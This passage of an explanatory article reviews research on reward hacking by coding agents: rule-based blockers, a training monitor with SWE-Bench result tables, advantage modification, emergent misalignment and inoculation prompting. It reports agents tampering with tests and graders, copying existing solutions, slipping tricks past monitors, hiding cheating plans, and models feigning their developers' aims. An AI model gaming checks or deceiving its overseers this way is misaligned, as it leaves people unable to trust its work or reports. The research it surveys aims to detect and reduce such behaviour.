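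The team reports that the blocker "effectively eliminated" the cheating, but it bases this on its own inspection of the agents' actions and gives no rate. The rule also covers only what the team thought to include. For example, an agent allowed to install software might be able to install a later release of the same program that already contains the fix.

### Watching how an agent gets its answer

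In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team went further and penalised suspicious behaviour during training. The team first reviewed how agents behaved in an environment where several known loopholes had already been closed. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the grading software passed less often than average, so those tricks no longer seemed to help. But the agent searched for an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of these passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts.

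The team then added a monitor that checked the commands, network connections and edits in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowered the reward. At regular intervals, another AI system reviewed a sample of attempts for new tricks, and the team added the recurring ones to the list. The list can therefore change along with the agent, which is an advantage over a blocker with fixed rules.

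The table separates passes that triggered the monitor from those that didn't, for models trained with and without it:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without monitor | Clean passes, with monitor | Suspicious passes, without monitor | Suspicious passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
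| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

An ordinary test score would be misleading here. Adding the averages gives a total pass rate of 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it, so a developer who looked only at the total would choose the model that cheated more.

These results are impressive, but the same monitor was used both to shape the training and to classify passes as clean. If the agent had learned a trick that the monitor didn't recognise, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker, the resulting passes would appear in the table as clean. The regular reviews make this less likely, but a separate check by people who hadn't built the monitor would be more convincing.

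The monitor judged the agents' actions. This may be safer than judging what they write about those actions, because penalising a model for openly planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan and cheat anyway.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so the checks have to improve with them. Its experiments support this fairly well, since new tricks appeared after the team blocked the old ones. But it also calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation, which goes further than the theorem it cites from Skalse and colleagues.

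### Changing what training teaches

Developers can also leave a loophole open and change what a model learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a number called the advantage determines how strongly training reinforces each attempt. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) modified this number to discourage cheating. In an environment that allowed cheating, the hack rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1% for one small language model and from 75.2% to 16.0% for a slightly larger one. Both models also got better at programming. The larger one's score on a set of programming puzzles rose from 14.0 to 24.5, presumably because it now had to solve more of the problems.

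Reducing cheating matters partly because a model that learns to cheat can start to misbehave in other ways. Thaman describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined models that had learned to reward hack during training on programming tasks. In some tests, the models also behaved in ways that resembled sabotage and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. In an earlier example, a model that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave dangerous medical advice.

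Anthropic has used inoculation prompting as one remedy. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, for instance that it may reward hack on programming tasks. They leave this permission out when people use the model.

Giving the model permission to cheat is meant to separate cheating from disobedience. If a model is told to solve a problem properly and is rewarded for cheating, training may also reinforce ignoring what people want. With permission, cheating doesn't go against the instructions, so there is less reason for the habit to spread to other tasks. The loophole stays open, and the model can still earn points by using it.

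In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy and two others. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour and then asked them unrelated questions. All three remedies greatly reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on the usual tests, but bad behaviour returned when a question resembled the training examples.

Another remedy was to mix harmless examples into the training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

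The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25.0% when a prompt asked the model to format its answers like code.

After training with an inoculation prompt, using that prompt again could bring the bad behaviour back, and so could innocent prompts of a similar form. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt did this more strongly when it put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

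It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the rates vary a lot. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, in which a model learned to tell obvious lies, and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 after inoculation. The original experiment had a similarly low rate for the same model and data. Dubiński and colleagues also found less of the problem when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably had both features, so Dubiński and colleagues' worst results may not apply to it.

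Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applied the method at an earlier stage of training, also found that negating the prompt often still led to misaligned behaviour. If reward hacking works the same way, a user who tells a model not to cheat could make it more likely to cheat.
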